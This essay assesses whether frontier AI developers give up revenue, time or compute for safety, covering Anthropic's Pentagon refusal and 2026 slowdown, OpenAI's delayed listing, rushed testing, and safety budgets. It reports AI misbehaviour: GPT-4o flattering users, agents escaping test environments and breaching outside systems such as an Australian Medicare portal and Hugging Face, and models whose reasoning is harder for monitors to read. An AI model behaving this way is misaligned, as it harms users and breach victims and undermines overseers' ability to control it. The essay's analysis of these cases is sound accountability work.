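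Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, told a court in March that hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue were at risk from defence work alone. He said the total could reach "multiple billions of dollars" if customers interpreted the government's actions broadly, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. Rao had a reason to emphasise the damage, since Anthropic was asking the court to stop the government. A $3 billion loss would equal about 9% of the $33.1 billion that Anthropic took in during the first nine months of the year. Anthropic's revenue still grew very quickly, but it might have grown faster without the dispute.

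Anthropic also gained from refusing. It became more popular, and within days Claude was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. The refusal probably also pleased employees who would have hated to work on surveillance. Anthropic could have foreseen some of these gains, but it knew about the threats before it refused, and it has kept its two limits for months while the costs continued.

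Anthropic can be compared with the companies that accepted the Pentagon's terms. xAI had already signed an agreement and Google was close to one, Common Dreams reported at the time. OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of Anthropic's deadline. It accepted all lawful uses, but said its contract and technical controls still ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Altman later admitted that the deal was rushed and looked "opportunistic and sloppy". If OpenAI's protections work as it described, it may have obtained much of what Anthropic wanted while losing far less. Outsiders would need the full contract to judge this.

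The refusal is still the best public evidence that a frontier developer will knowingly risk a large loss to protect outsiders. It is hard to reconcile with a strict version of hypothesis (c), that companies act responsibly only where it pays. However, the price was revenue. Anthropic didn't have to train its next model any more slowly, so the refusal is little evidence of whether it would accept slower progress.

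Amodei also said in his statement that Anthropic had earlier given up "several hundred million dollars" in revenue when it stopped serving firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. This is weaker evidence because the amount is Anthropic's own estimate and the cutoff also made it harder for Chinese competitors to learn from Claude.

### Anthropic's slowdown of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced four separate forms of restraint, which news reports sometimes conflated. Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. It had limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring. And it promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research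 on improving later ones.

Amodei said no incident had prompted the six-week training delay and that Anthropic wanted to hold itself to "a higher standard of safety", according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). He considered the delay a large concession because the leading American developers are close together and Chinese models usually trail them by no more than six to 12 months.

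Anthropic's delay in training its next model does not affect the models already on sale (Rojas 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*), so the company loses only some of what the next one would have earned. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter, or about $1.3 billion a week. If the next model would have raised this by a fifth and arrives six weeks late, the delay would cost roughly $1.6 billion in revenue. This is only an illustration, since nobody outside Anthropic knows how much the model will earn or whether engineers can make up some of the time.

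Even a loss of that size would be about 0.1% of Anthropic's market value, far too small to detect in a day's trading. On the day of the announcement, the shares rose 15.9% to close at $106.45, and each of the seven founders gained about $3.5 billion on paper. Investors may have liked the essay, but they were also reacting to other news. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) described weekend rumours, which Anthropic had not confirmed, of a breakthrough in using its AI to defeat encryption.

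Anthropic had other reasons to want to look careful. On the day it went public, more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters, and days earlier a coalition organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. The delay could have been meant to win back critics. But Anthropic is also moving more than 100 employees, including senior leaders, from model-building teams to safety and security work, which would be a large sacrifice to make just to improve its image.

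Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reported an estimate from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The forecasters think this is slightly too low. Three days is about 7% of the delay. The effect is small because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods during the delay, and can use existing models to help.

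If Anthropic's research falls behind by only a few days, as the estimate suggests, the delay barely reduces its lead in the race to automate AI research, even if customers get a new product six weeks late. Amodei's argument about lost time is therefore stronger for sales than for research. But the estimate depends on many uncertain assumptions, and it measures time rather than safety. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to fix a serious security weakness before the model exists, the benefit could far outweigh three lost days of research.

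**The 14-day wait.** Amodei proposed a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted 14 days, between a sixth and a quarter of that, and only as an experiment. Lifland's group estimated that a 14-day wait, if kept up throughout the period of rapid automation, would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same forecasting model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They explained that the delay is small because researchers would keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse.

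The mathematician Olle Häggström was much less impressed in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He assumed that there might be six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and dangerously capable AI, in which case waiting 14 days each time would add at most 12 weeks. He compared this to driving towards a cliff in thick fog at 85 kilometres an hour instead of 90. Anthropic will also decide which models "advance the frontier" and so require a wait.

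**Would Anthropic slow down alone?** A month before the announcement, Mowshowitz had read the company's S-1 as saying that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators on its own, but would slow its progress only together with the rest of the industry. He also thought the filing downplayed Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The later delay contradicts his reading of the S-1 if any solo slowdown counts. But Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable" in his essay, and the solo measures are small compared with what he wants the law to require. This is close to what hypothesis (b), that leaders care about safety but competition limits them, would predict.

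January will be a better test, because Amodei said that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. But Anthropic hasn't published what would satisfy it. If it told its embedded evaluators now which problems it had to fix before training could begin, they could later report whether it had.

The pause in general releases may be the more expensive measure. Anthropic has already paid to train a finished model, and each week of delay loses sales that may go to rivals. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". But the pause also protects Anthropic from being blamed for a cyberattack within weeks of its listing, and a company that cared only about profit might have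 done the same. The cost of the pause depends on how many launches Anthropic delayed and for how long, which it hasn't disclosed.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judged Anthropic's overall record mixed. He wrote that the company sometimes does the right thing when this hurts it in the near term and sometimes doesn't, and that events sometimes force its decisions in ways outsiders can't easily see.

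### OpenAI's postponed share listing

On 12 September 2026, Altman said in an interview with Fortune that OpenAI would not go public that year. *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026) quotes him as calling it "an ill-advised moment to go public". He said OpenAI had a lot of work to do on safety, alignment and cooperation with governments, and was happy to do it as a private company. He also said the state of the markets was not the reason for the delay, according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026).

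The price could be substantial. ABC News reported that Anthropic's offering two months later raised more than $80 billion. OpenAI may have given up a chance to raise a similar amount. But it lost only the use of that money until a later listing, and it could still raise money privately. Investors had committed more than $100 billion to it earlier in 2026.

OpenAI also had ordinary reasons to wait. Its losses were widening, Anthropic had overtaken it on revenue, and its agents had hacked Hugging Face that July. OpenAI would have had to explain all of this to investors in a prospectus, and they could have sued if it misled them. Waiting postponed that scrutiny and kept open the option of listing when its finances looked better.

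Altman's explanation may still be true. Studies of coal mines suggest that public shareholders can make companies less careful, so a leader who expected a difficult year might sensibly want to stay private. But postponing a listing doesn't slow any training run or add any safety test. We would need to know what OpenAI did as a private company that it couldn't have done as a public one before treating the delay as evidence of responsibility.

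Anthropic went public in November, after Amodei had called for slower progress on the day of Altman's announcement. Going ahead with a listing is only weak evidence against caution, just as postponing one is only weak evidence for it. Anthropic could use the money for safety research, for chips that make its models more capable, or for both.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it praised bad ideas and encouraged doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

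OpenAI published its own, unusually frank account in early May. The update had done well in automated tests, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update because users had responded well. It called this the wrong decision, and said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably weakened the signals that kept flattery in check.

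In November 2025, the *New York Times* reported that people who used the new version in the trial were more likely to come back to ChatGPT every day. OpenAI therefore had to weigh a measurable commercial gain against a vague warning from a few experts. Caution would have meant a delay of perhaps a few weeks while specialists investigated the experts' suspicion. Nobody at OpenAI needed to think that profit mattered more than users' mental health, because figures for daily use were more persuasive than an impression.

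OpenAI deserves some credit for quickly withdrawing the update that made its model flatter users and for explaining the error. But the flattery had already become a public embarrassment, so OpenAI gave up little by being cautious.

A later episode counts more against hypothesis (a), that safety and profit mostly coincide. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it had trained to flatter people less. Many customers protested that they missed the old model's warmth, and OpenAI restored it for paying users within about a day. Customers can reward a company for caution only if they want the safer product, and a vocal group wanted the older one.

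### Less time for tests, and late safety reports

OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 and making it safer before releasing it in March 2023. In July 2024, the *Washington Post* reported that employees had squeezed the main safety tests of GPT-4o into a single week, and that the company had planned a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. One person told the newspaper that they had "basically failed at the process". OpenAI said the launch had been stressful for its teams but that it had not cut corners.

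In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that some testers of OpenAI's o3 model had less than a week to examine it. Someone who had tested GPT-4 said some of its dangerous capabilities became apparent only two months into testing. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation, and had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. METR wrote that it had tested o3 before release in a "relatively short time".

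Fewer days don't necessarily mean less testing. If software can do in an afternoon what once took a team a month, a company could test more thoroughly in less time. But automation helps most with questions somebody has already thought to ask, and the GPT-4 discovery that took two months apparently didn't come from such a question. To test whether a schedule allows enough time, researchers could give several groups access to the same model and record when each serious problem first turned up. If most appeared after the date the company would normally have released the model, the schedule was too short.

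The same race led Google to release Gemini 2.5 Pro before its safety report was ready. The model became available on 25 March 2025, and the first report, a six-page model card, followed on 16 April. It contained little about tests for dangerous capabilities. Google said that it had tested the model before release. If so, only the writing remained, and waiting for it would have delayed the release by about three weeks. Google could probably have finished the report sooner if release had depended on it.

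OpenAI went further that April and published no separate safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model. That exemption may be reasonable, but OpenAI decides which of its models qualify.

DeepSeek published detailed safety tests of its R1 model eight months after releasing it. Anyone could download the weights from January 2025, but the tests didn't appear until September, in a *Nature* paper whose reviewers had asked for more information about safety. DeepSeek reported that R1 on its own was moderately safe, about as safe as an older version of GPT-4o, and considerably safer with an additional filter. It advised others who ran the model to add a similar filter, which would have been useful advice when the model was released. If the tests had found something dangerous, DeepSeek couldn't have recalled the downloaded copies, whereas Google could have switched Gemini off.

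DeepSeek did accept one small loss in capability. It reported in its original paper that R1 scored about 64% on a test of factual questions in Chinese, and would have scored above 70% without the safety training that made it refuse some of them. This is some evidence that DeepSeek doesn't ignore safety. But Chinese law also requires chatbots to avoid certain political topics, so some of those refusals may have protected DeepSeek rather than the public.

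### Meta's chatbot rules and xAI's image tool

In August 2025, Reuters revealed that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. Legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the rules. Meta confirmed that the rules were authentic. After Reuters asked about them, it removed the passages that allowed these conversations, which it called erroneous and inconsistent with its policies.

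Two people also told Reuters that Zuckerberg had complained that safety restrictions were making the chatbots boring. If they were right, Meta's chief executive thought caution was reducing the time people spent with the product too much. Both sources were anonymous, and Meta did not comment on this claim. In January 2026, shortly before a trial in New Mexico over the safety of children on its platforms, Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a version with parental controls. Meta gave up some use of the product by doing this, but it also had to consider how a jury would view its conduct.

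xAI had a similar choice the same month, after people had used Grok to make sexualised images of real women and children. Its first major restriction, on 9 January, was to limit image generation on X to paying subscribers. The British government objected that this had turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service. About five days later, with regulators in several countries investigating, xAI said that it had blocked all users from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes.

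Musk said that Grok refused illegal requests, that he knew of no case in which it had made naked images of minors, and that xAI blocked any trick that got around its rules. Requiring payment may have discouraged some abuse, because payment identifies the user. Still, as hypothesis (c) predicts, xAI first chose the restriction that could bring in money, and removed the feature only when keeping it had become expensive.

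### When companies reported the incidents of 2026

During the summer of 2026, AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta got out of their test environments and in some cases entered other organisations' systems. A company that finds such an incident has to decide how soon to tell the victim and the public. Disclosure exposes the company to lawsuits and regulation, which it can avoid by staying silent unless someone finds out.

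In June, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal that held Medicare data. The government didn't learn of this until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). Until then, officials couldn't check what the agent had seen or close the gap it had used. Australia's prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

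How to judge the delay depends mostly on when OpenAI knew about the breach. If it recognised the breach in June, it chose not to tell a government what had happened to its citizens' health data. If it found the breach only while reviewing old records after the Hugging Face hack, the main failure was poor monitoring. This second explanation is plausible, because Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, described a separate problem in OpenAI's training that lasted for months and went unnoticed until after the hack. Poor monitoring may itself result from haste, but it is a different fault from concealment.

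By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). Anthropic disclosed four break-ins between 30 July and 9 September. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), it said that a configuration error had connected its tests to the internet. It concluded that its models had acted recklessly. Meta and Google also confirmed incidents.

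These disclosures damaged all four companies, but the companies made them when attention was already intense and each could point to the others. A better measure of candour would be how many days a company takes to tell the victim after discovering an incident. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta could all publish that figure without revealing how any of the break-ins worked.

### What a list of famous cases can't establish

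| Decision | Price of caution | Size | Paid? | Other gain for the company | Reversible? | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Google hold back chatbots, 2022 | Being first | Small as expected, huge in hindsight | Yes | Reputation | No, the lead was lost | Companies, press |
| Anthropic cuts off China-linked firms, 2025 | Revenue | Hundreds of millions of dollars | Yes | Rivals lose access to Claude | Yes | Anthropic |
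| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms, 2026 | Revenue | Hundreds of millions, possibly billions | Yes | Popularity | Partly | Court records |
| Anthropic delays pretraining, 2026 | Time | Six weeks, or 2–3 days of progress | Yes, if the delay lasts | Goodwill | Yes, except for time already lost | Anthropic |
| Anthropic pauses general releases, 2026 | Sales | Unknown | Yes | Less risk of scandal | Yes | Anthropic |
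| Anthropic adopts a 14-day wait, 2026 | Research speed | About 2–4 weeks if kept up | Not yet known | Support for its proposed law | Yes | Anthropic |
| OpenAI postpones its listing, 2026 | Public capital | Possibly large, but temporary | Yes | Less disclosure | Yes | OpenAI |
| OpenAI releases the GPT-4o update, 2025 | Time | Perhaps a few weeks | Only after complaints | More daily use | Yes for the model | OpenAI, press |
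| OpenAI shortens tests, 2024–2025 | Time | Weeks or months per model | No | Earlier releases | Mostly | Anonymous testers |
| Google publishes its Gemini report late, 2025 | Time | About three weeks | No | Earlier release | Yes | Dated documents |
| DeepSeek publishes R1's safety tests late, 2025 | Time | Up to eight months | No | Fame and wide use | No | DeepSeek |
| Meta lets chatbots be romantic with minors, 2025 | Time spent by users | Unknown | Only after press questions | More use | Yes for the rules | Leaked document |
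| xAI restricts Grok's image tool slowly, 2026 | A popular feature | Unknown | Late | Possibly subscriptions | No for the images | Regulators, press |
| Australia learns late of the Medicare breach, 2026 | Embarrassment | Unknown | No | Months without scrutiny | No | Australian government |

The number of rows for each company is a poor basis for ranking them, because it depends partly on who reports the examples. Most examples of restraint come from Anthropic, whose chief executive writes long essays about its sacrifices, while most examples of haste come from leaks or from journalists and regulators, who focus more on companies with famous products.

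Suppose that two companies each made 20 difficult decisions and were cautious in exactly half. The first announces eight of its ten cautious decisions, and reporters discover two of its hasty ones. The second announces two cautious decisions, and reporters discover six hasty ones. The first company's public record is then 80% cautious and the second's is 25%, even though they behaved identically. (These numbers are invented, but nobody knows the true ones for any developer.)

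For the same reason, we can't tell from the table how often companies choose caution, how much they usually give up for it, or whether they are becoming more or less careful. The table also leaves out decisions that never became events. For example, a manager at Google might quietly decline to start a dangerous project, or someone at Moonshot might skip a test without consequence. Researchers could avoid much of this bias by using a rule to choose cases, such as including every flagship model the largest developers have released since 2024, and asking each company the five questions about every release.

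Famous cases can still disprove sweeping claims. The Pentagon dispute is strong evidence against the view that no AI company will risk serious money for a principle, and the GPT-4o update is strong evidence against the view that customers' preferences will keep products safe. Neither case helps much in predicting what a company would do if caution meant falling a year behind its rivals, because no frontier developer is publicly known to have fallen that far behind for the sake of caution.

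## How companies divide money, computing power and staff

Companies rarely make high-profile decisions, but they have to divide their chips and staff every week, whether or not anyone outside is watching. A chip-hour used to test a model for deception can't be used to train the next model or serve customers, so a record of how a company uses its chip-hours is direct evidence of its priorities.

What a company cuts to make room for safety also matters. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that can take chips for safety research from its customers or from capability research. If racing at full speed carried a 75% risk of catastrophe, taking chips from customers early on reduced the risk to 51%. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research did at most one percentage point better. These results depend on assumptions about how fast safety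 research advances, but they suggest that a company could reduce the danger considerably by giving up some sales, without falling behind in capability. That would weaken the excuse that competition leaves no room for more safety work. However, a company with fewer sales may be able to afford fewer chips the following year.

Budgets are hard to interpret because much safety work also improves the product. OpenAI lists reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, among its techniques for alignment. The same technique made ChatGPT pleasant enough to sell. Suppose a company spends 4% of its research budget on work that only reduces danger and 8% on work that both reduces danger and pleases customers. It could truthfully report either 4% or 12% as safety spending, and most companies would choose the higher figure.

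Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, concluded that the boundary of capability research is too fuzzy to define exactly. They would rather count some harmless work as capability research than let companies relabel capability research as something else. That is sensible for a legal limit on capability research, but using the same definition to measure spending would make companies' safety budgets look smaller than they are.

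### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised the effort "20% of the compute [computing power] we've secured to date". It was the most specific promise any frontier developer had made about safety resources, but it left two things unclear.

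OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, which was a fixed amount, and the company was growing quickly. It later said that its computing capacity was about 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. If "secured" meant only the chips running in 2023, a fifth of them would have been about 7% of OpenAI's capacity in 2024 and 2% in 2025. If it included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, the promise was larger.

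The schedule was also unclear. One person familiar with the team said nobody had explained whether the promise meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the last year (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). Under the last reading, OpenAI could refuse almost every request until the middle of 2026 without breaking its promise.

About six people told Kahn that the team never received anything close to 20%. It got a much smaller allocation in OpenAI's ordinary quarterly budget, and executives routinely turned down its requests for extra chips between budgets. The team published a paper on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one of these people said the team lacked the chips for its more ambitious ideas.

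Five of the sources said the shortage got worse after the board's failed attempt to dismiss Altman in November 2023. Ilya Sutskever, who led the team with Jan Leike, had voted for the dismissal and never returned to work, so the team lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the shortage had existed from the beginning. In May 2024, days after both leaders resigned, OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 and reassigned its members.

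Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions. But the sources agree on the main point, and Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Every research team probably wants more chips than it gets, so the refusals alone don't prove that OpenAI favoured products over safety. It would help to know how often executives refused similar requests from other teams. If they turned down 80% of the safety team's requests and 30% of everyone else's, that would be strong evidence that safety was a low priority.

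That August, after US senators had asked about the promise, Altman said OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the whole company. This commitment was no longer limited to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, but it let OpenAI count any safety work, including work on current products, which the 2023 announcement had explicitly treated as separate. The four years in the original promise end in July 2027. OpenAI could still show whether it is keeping that promise by publishing how many chip-hours it has devoted to aligning superintelligence since 2023.

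### What OpenAI has announced since

OpenAI has reorganised its safety staff several times since then. In October 2024 it closed its AGI Readiness team, which studied whether the company and the world were prepared for very capable AI. It created a Mission Alignment team in September 2024 and dissolved it in February 2026. Staff may continue a closed team's work elsewhere in the company, but the resources become harder to track. Meta similarly split up its Responsible AI team in 2023 and moved most of the members to its generative AI group.

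OpenAI has also paid for outside research. In December 2023 it announced $10 million in grants for superalignment research, and in February 2026 it announced $7.5 million for an alignment fund led by the British government. These sums are useful to academics but small for a company that spends billions of dollars a year on chips.

The 20% figure came up again in August 2026, after OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported that OpenAI had paused some frontier training and added new safety monitoring. With a 20% overhead, a job that used to need 100 chip-hours now needs 120. Monitoring takes a sixth of that total, and nothing for jobs that OpenAI doesn't monitor. This takes real computing power, but it doesn't fulfil the 2023 promise, which was about research. Monitoring also protects OpenAI from another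 expensive scandal.

### The figures for each company

The most useful published figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), which proposes that developers disclose how they allocate computing power and gives a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation. Safety work took about 6% of the company's computing power for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

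The 6% excludes the chips that serve customers, so safety research gets a smaller share of Anthropic's total computing power. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown in which capability research takes 64% of a company's computing power and other research takes 4%, which is also about 6% of the computing power used for research.

*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports from the S-1 filing that Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing power in the second quarter of 2026 and took in $11.6 billion in revenue. If we assume that half of that spending went to research, and that 6% of the research spending went to safety, safety work used about $170 million of computing power. That is about 1.5% of revenue, excluding salaries. The week in July may also have been unusual, because a single large training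 run can change the shares a lot.

Anthropic said it would expect its numbers to change if developers coordinated on slowing down. Hypothesis (b), that leaders care about safety but competition limits them, predicts the same change. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, also blames competition for underinvestment at every frontier company. The November slowdown allows an earlier test. With a training run postponed and staff moving to safety work, a second snapshot now should show a share well above 6%. If it doesn't, the chips have probably gone to other capability research.

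| Developer | Published figure | Who produced it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Safety takes 6% of research computing power, July 2026 | The company, from one week of records | Customer use, salaries, other weeks |
| Anthropic | More than 100 employees moving to safety and security, November 2026 | The company | How many already worked there |
| OpenAI | About 25 people on Superalignment, May 2024 | Kahn | Every other safety team |
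| OpenAI | Staff on the safety of human-level AI fell from about 30 to 16 in 2024 | Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher | Staff working on the safety of current products |
| OpenAI | Monitoring adds 20% to computing needs, August 2026 | The company | Research, and work it doesn't monitor |
| Google DeepMind | Main long-term safety team grew 39% in 2023 and 37% in part of 2024 | The team | Its size |

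The two growth rates for Google DeepMind compound to about 90%, which could mean the team grew from 20 people to 38 or from 100 to 190. Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have not published comparable figures, though they may employ safety staff under other titles.

Securities filings contain little information about safety at any of the listed companies. American accounting rules require a total for research and development but no separate line for safety. Alphabet reported $49.3 billion for 2024 and Meta $43.9 billion, and these totals include work on products such as phones and virtual reality headsets. Anthropic's filing reported $8.945 billion in computing and infrastructure expense for the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), and that figure also combines research with serving customers.

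Several summary websites fill these gaps with precise percentages of staff or budget for each developer. Many omit the date, the definition of safety work and who did the counting. Such figures are worthless as evidence, even when several sites repeat them.

Publications are easier to count. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss et al., 2025) identified 1,178 safety and reliability papers among 9,439 on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, or about 12%. The sample included universities as well as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so the 12% doesn't describe the companies alone. The paper also found that companies increasingly studied alignment and testing before release, and paid less attention to problems such as bias in models already in use.

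The share of a company's papers that are about safety can also rise without the company doing more safety research. Suppose it writes 90 capability papers and 10 safety papers a year and publishes them all, then stops publishing half of the capability papers to keep them from rivals. Safety's share of its published papers rises from 10% to 18%. Developers have become more secretive about their methods, and publishing safety work is good publicity, so publication shares probably overstate how much of their research is on safety.

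### Safety research that pays off sooner

Companies also direct resources within their safety teams. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to explain fully how neural networks work. Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within six to 18 months, along with some new basic research on how models think.

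He gave several reasons. Anthropic needs to investigate why its models have misbehaved, including in the break-ins of that summer, and this often requires knowing what a model was "thinking". Newer models can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an older model. Inspectors who read only the text may therefore miss more.

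Feasibility mattered too. Explaining a model completely has proved difficult, while methods that translate its internal activity into text are making progress. Anthropic already bases some of its working monitors on these methods, although Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

Commercial pressure could explain this change, because a monitor that works next year is useful to a company selling AI agents, while a theory of neural networks may never be. But Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve directly, with experiments to measure progress. The two teams read each other's work, so this isn't independent confirmation, but it makes a purely technical explanation more plausible. Neither change shows that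 a company is spending more or less on safety. Focusing on nearer-term work is probably right if dangerous AI is a year or two away, but if it is further off, both companies may be neglecting research that nobody else has the models and chips to do.

### When the budget doubles and the share halves

In an invented example, a developer's research budget grows from $1 billion to $4 billion in a year, while its safety budget grows from $100 million to $200 million. In the same year, the number of AI agents it runs on its internal systems grows from 1,000 to 8,000.

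| | First year | Second year | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety budget | $100 million | $200 million | Can safety researchers do more than before? |
| Safety's share of research | 10% | 5% | How does the company weigh safety against other research? |
| Safety's share of the added $3 billion | – | 3.3% | What did it prefer when it had new money to spend? |
| Safety budget per internal agent | $100,000 | $25,000 | Is safety work keeping up with what it has to oversee? |

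The company's spending on safety has doubled while safety's share has halved, so the company and a critic could each truthfully cite one of these changes. The 3.3% is the most informative figure for judging the company's priorities, because the 5% still partly reflects the previous year's choices. The budget per agent is probably better for judging the danger, though a cheaper method of monitoring could let $25,000 achieve as much as $100,000 did. Safety's share can also rise without any new safety work. If the company ran short of money and cut capability research to $800 million while leaving safety at $100 million, the share would rise from 10% to 11%.

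### A disclosure that would make companies comparable

Larsen and Dean propose that developers regularly publish how they use their computing power and have an independent auditor check the figures. The longer version of the proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), would have each company log every job's chip-hours, chip type and purpose. They estimate that, with extra safeguards, the error could stay around 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means six percentage points of all computing power, the audit would reliably detect a large cut in capability research but could entirely miss a safety programme the size of Anthropic's.

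A comparison of safety effort therefore needs more detail on the small categories. Every quarter, each developer would report its total chip-hours, converted to a common unit because chips differ in speed, and its number of full-time research staff. It would divide both into capability research, research that only reduces danger, and research that does both, and list customer service and safety monitoring separately. It would publish amounts as well as shares, and briefly describe each large project in the mixed category. Readers could then decide whether to count the mixed work as safety, and apply the same rule to OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek.

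## What insiders say

Employees can see many things that don't appear in a company's budget, such as why an executive refused a safety team's request for chips, or who cut a test short. Some have described what they saw in open letters, resignation notes, leaks and court testimony. Their accounts deserve more weight when they saw the events themselves and had something to lose by talking, and less when they are guessing or work for a rival.

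### A statement that cost little to sign

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Stan (2026) pointed out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

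Some of the signatories themselves help decide how fast AI advances. They include Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and its chief research officer Mark Chen, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety at Google. None of the first 20 signatories listed works at xAI or a Chinese developer.

The signatories said that every company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, added that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". This is hypothesis (b), that leaders care about safety but competition limits them. Kaplan and Pachocki should know, because they presumably hear the arguments when their companies decide whether to delay a model. The statement is therefore good evidence that the pressure exists, but much weaker evidence that these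 companies would slow down without it.

Signing also required very little. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, so their employees took no obvious risk by signing, and the executives who signed promised nothing about their own companies. Signing was probably a bit harder at Meta, which declined to comment, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works at the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he would like companies to start designing ways to slow down before the government gets involved. The statement would have been a better test if it had asked employers to do that.

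In 2024 nearly 200 workers at Google DeepMind, about 5% of its staff, signed a letter urging Google to end its military contracts. They were asking their employer to give up revenue, so each signature is stronger evidence of conviction than a signature on a statement that the chief executive also signed.

### Doubts about models nobody outside has seen

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, draws on anonymous interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believe their companies' strongest models can be released safely, because the models have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some think researchers can fix this, while others want to stop training new models. Several also feared that executives would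 choose profit over safety.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

A researcher who runs the tests can see whether a model breaks out of its test environment, but can only predict whether executives will choose profit. Anthropic's pause in general releases, which Amodei announced six days later, is some evidence that they won't. Nobody knows how many employees "many" means, since two dozen people are a tiny fraction of the two companies' staff and Mills's sources included some outsiders. Anonymous sources also face no consequences for exaggerating, and employees who own shares might even gain if investors conclude that the unreleased models are extraordinarily powerful.

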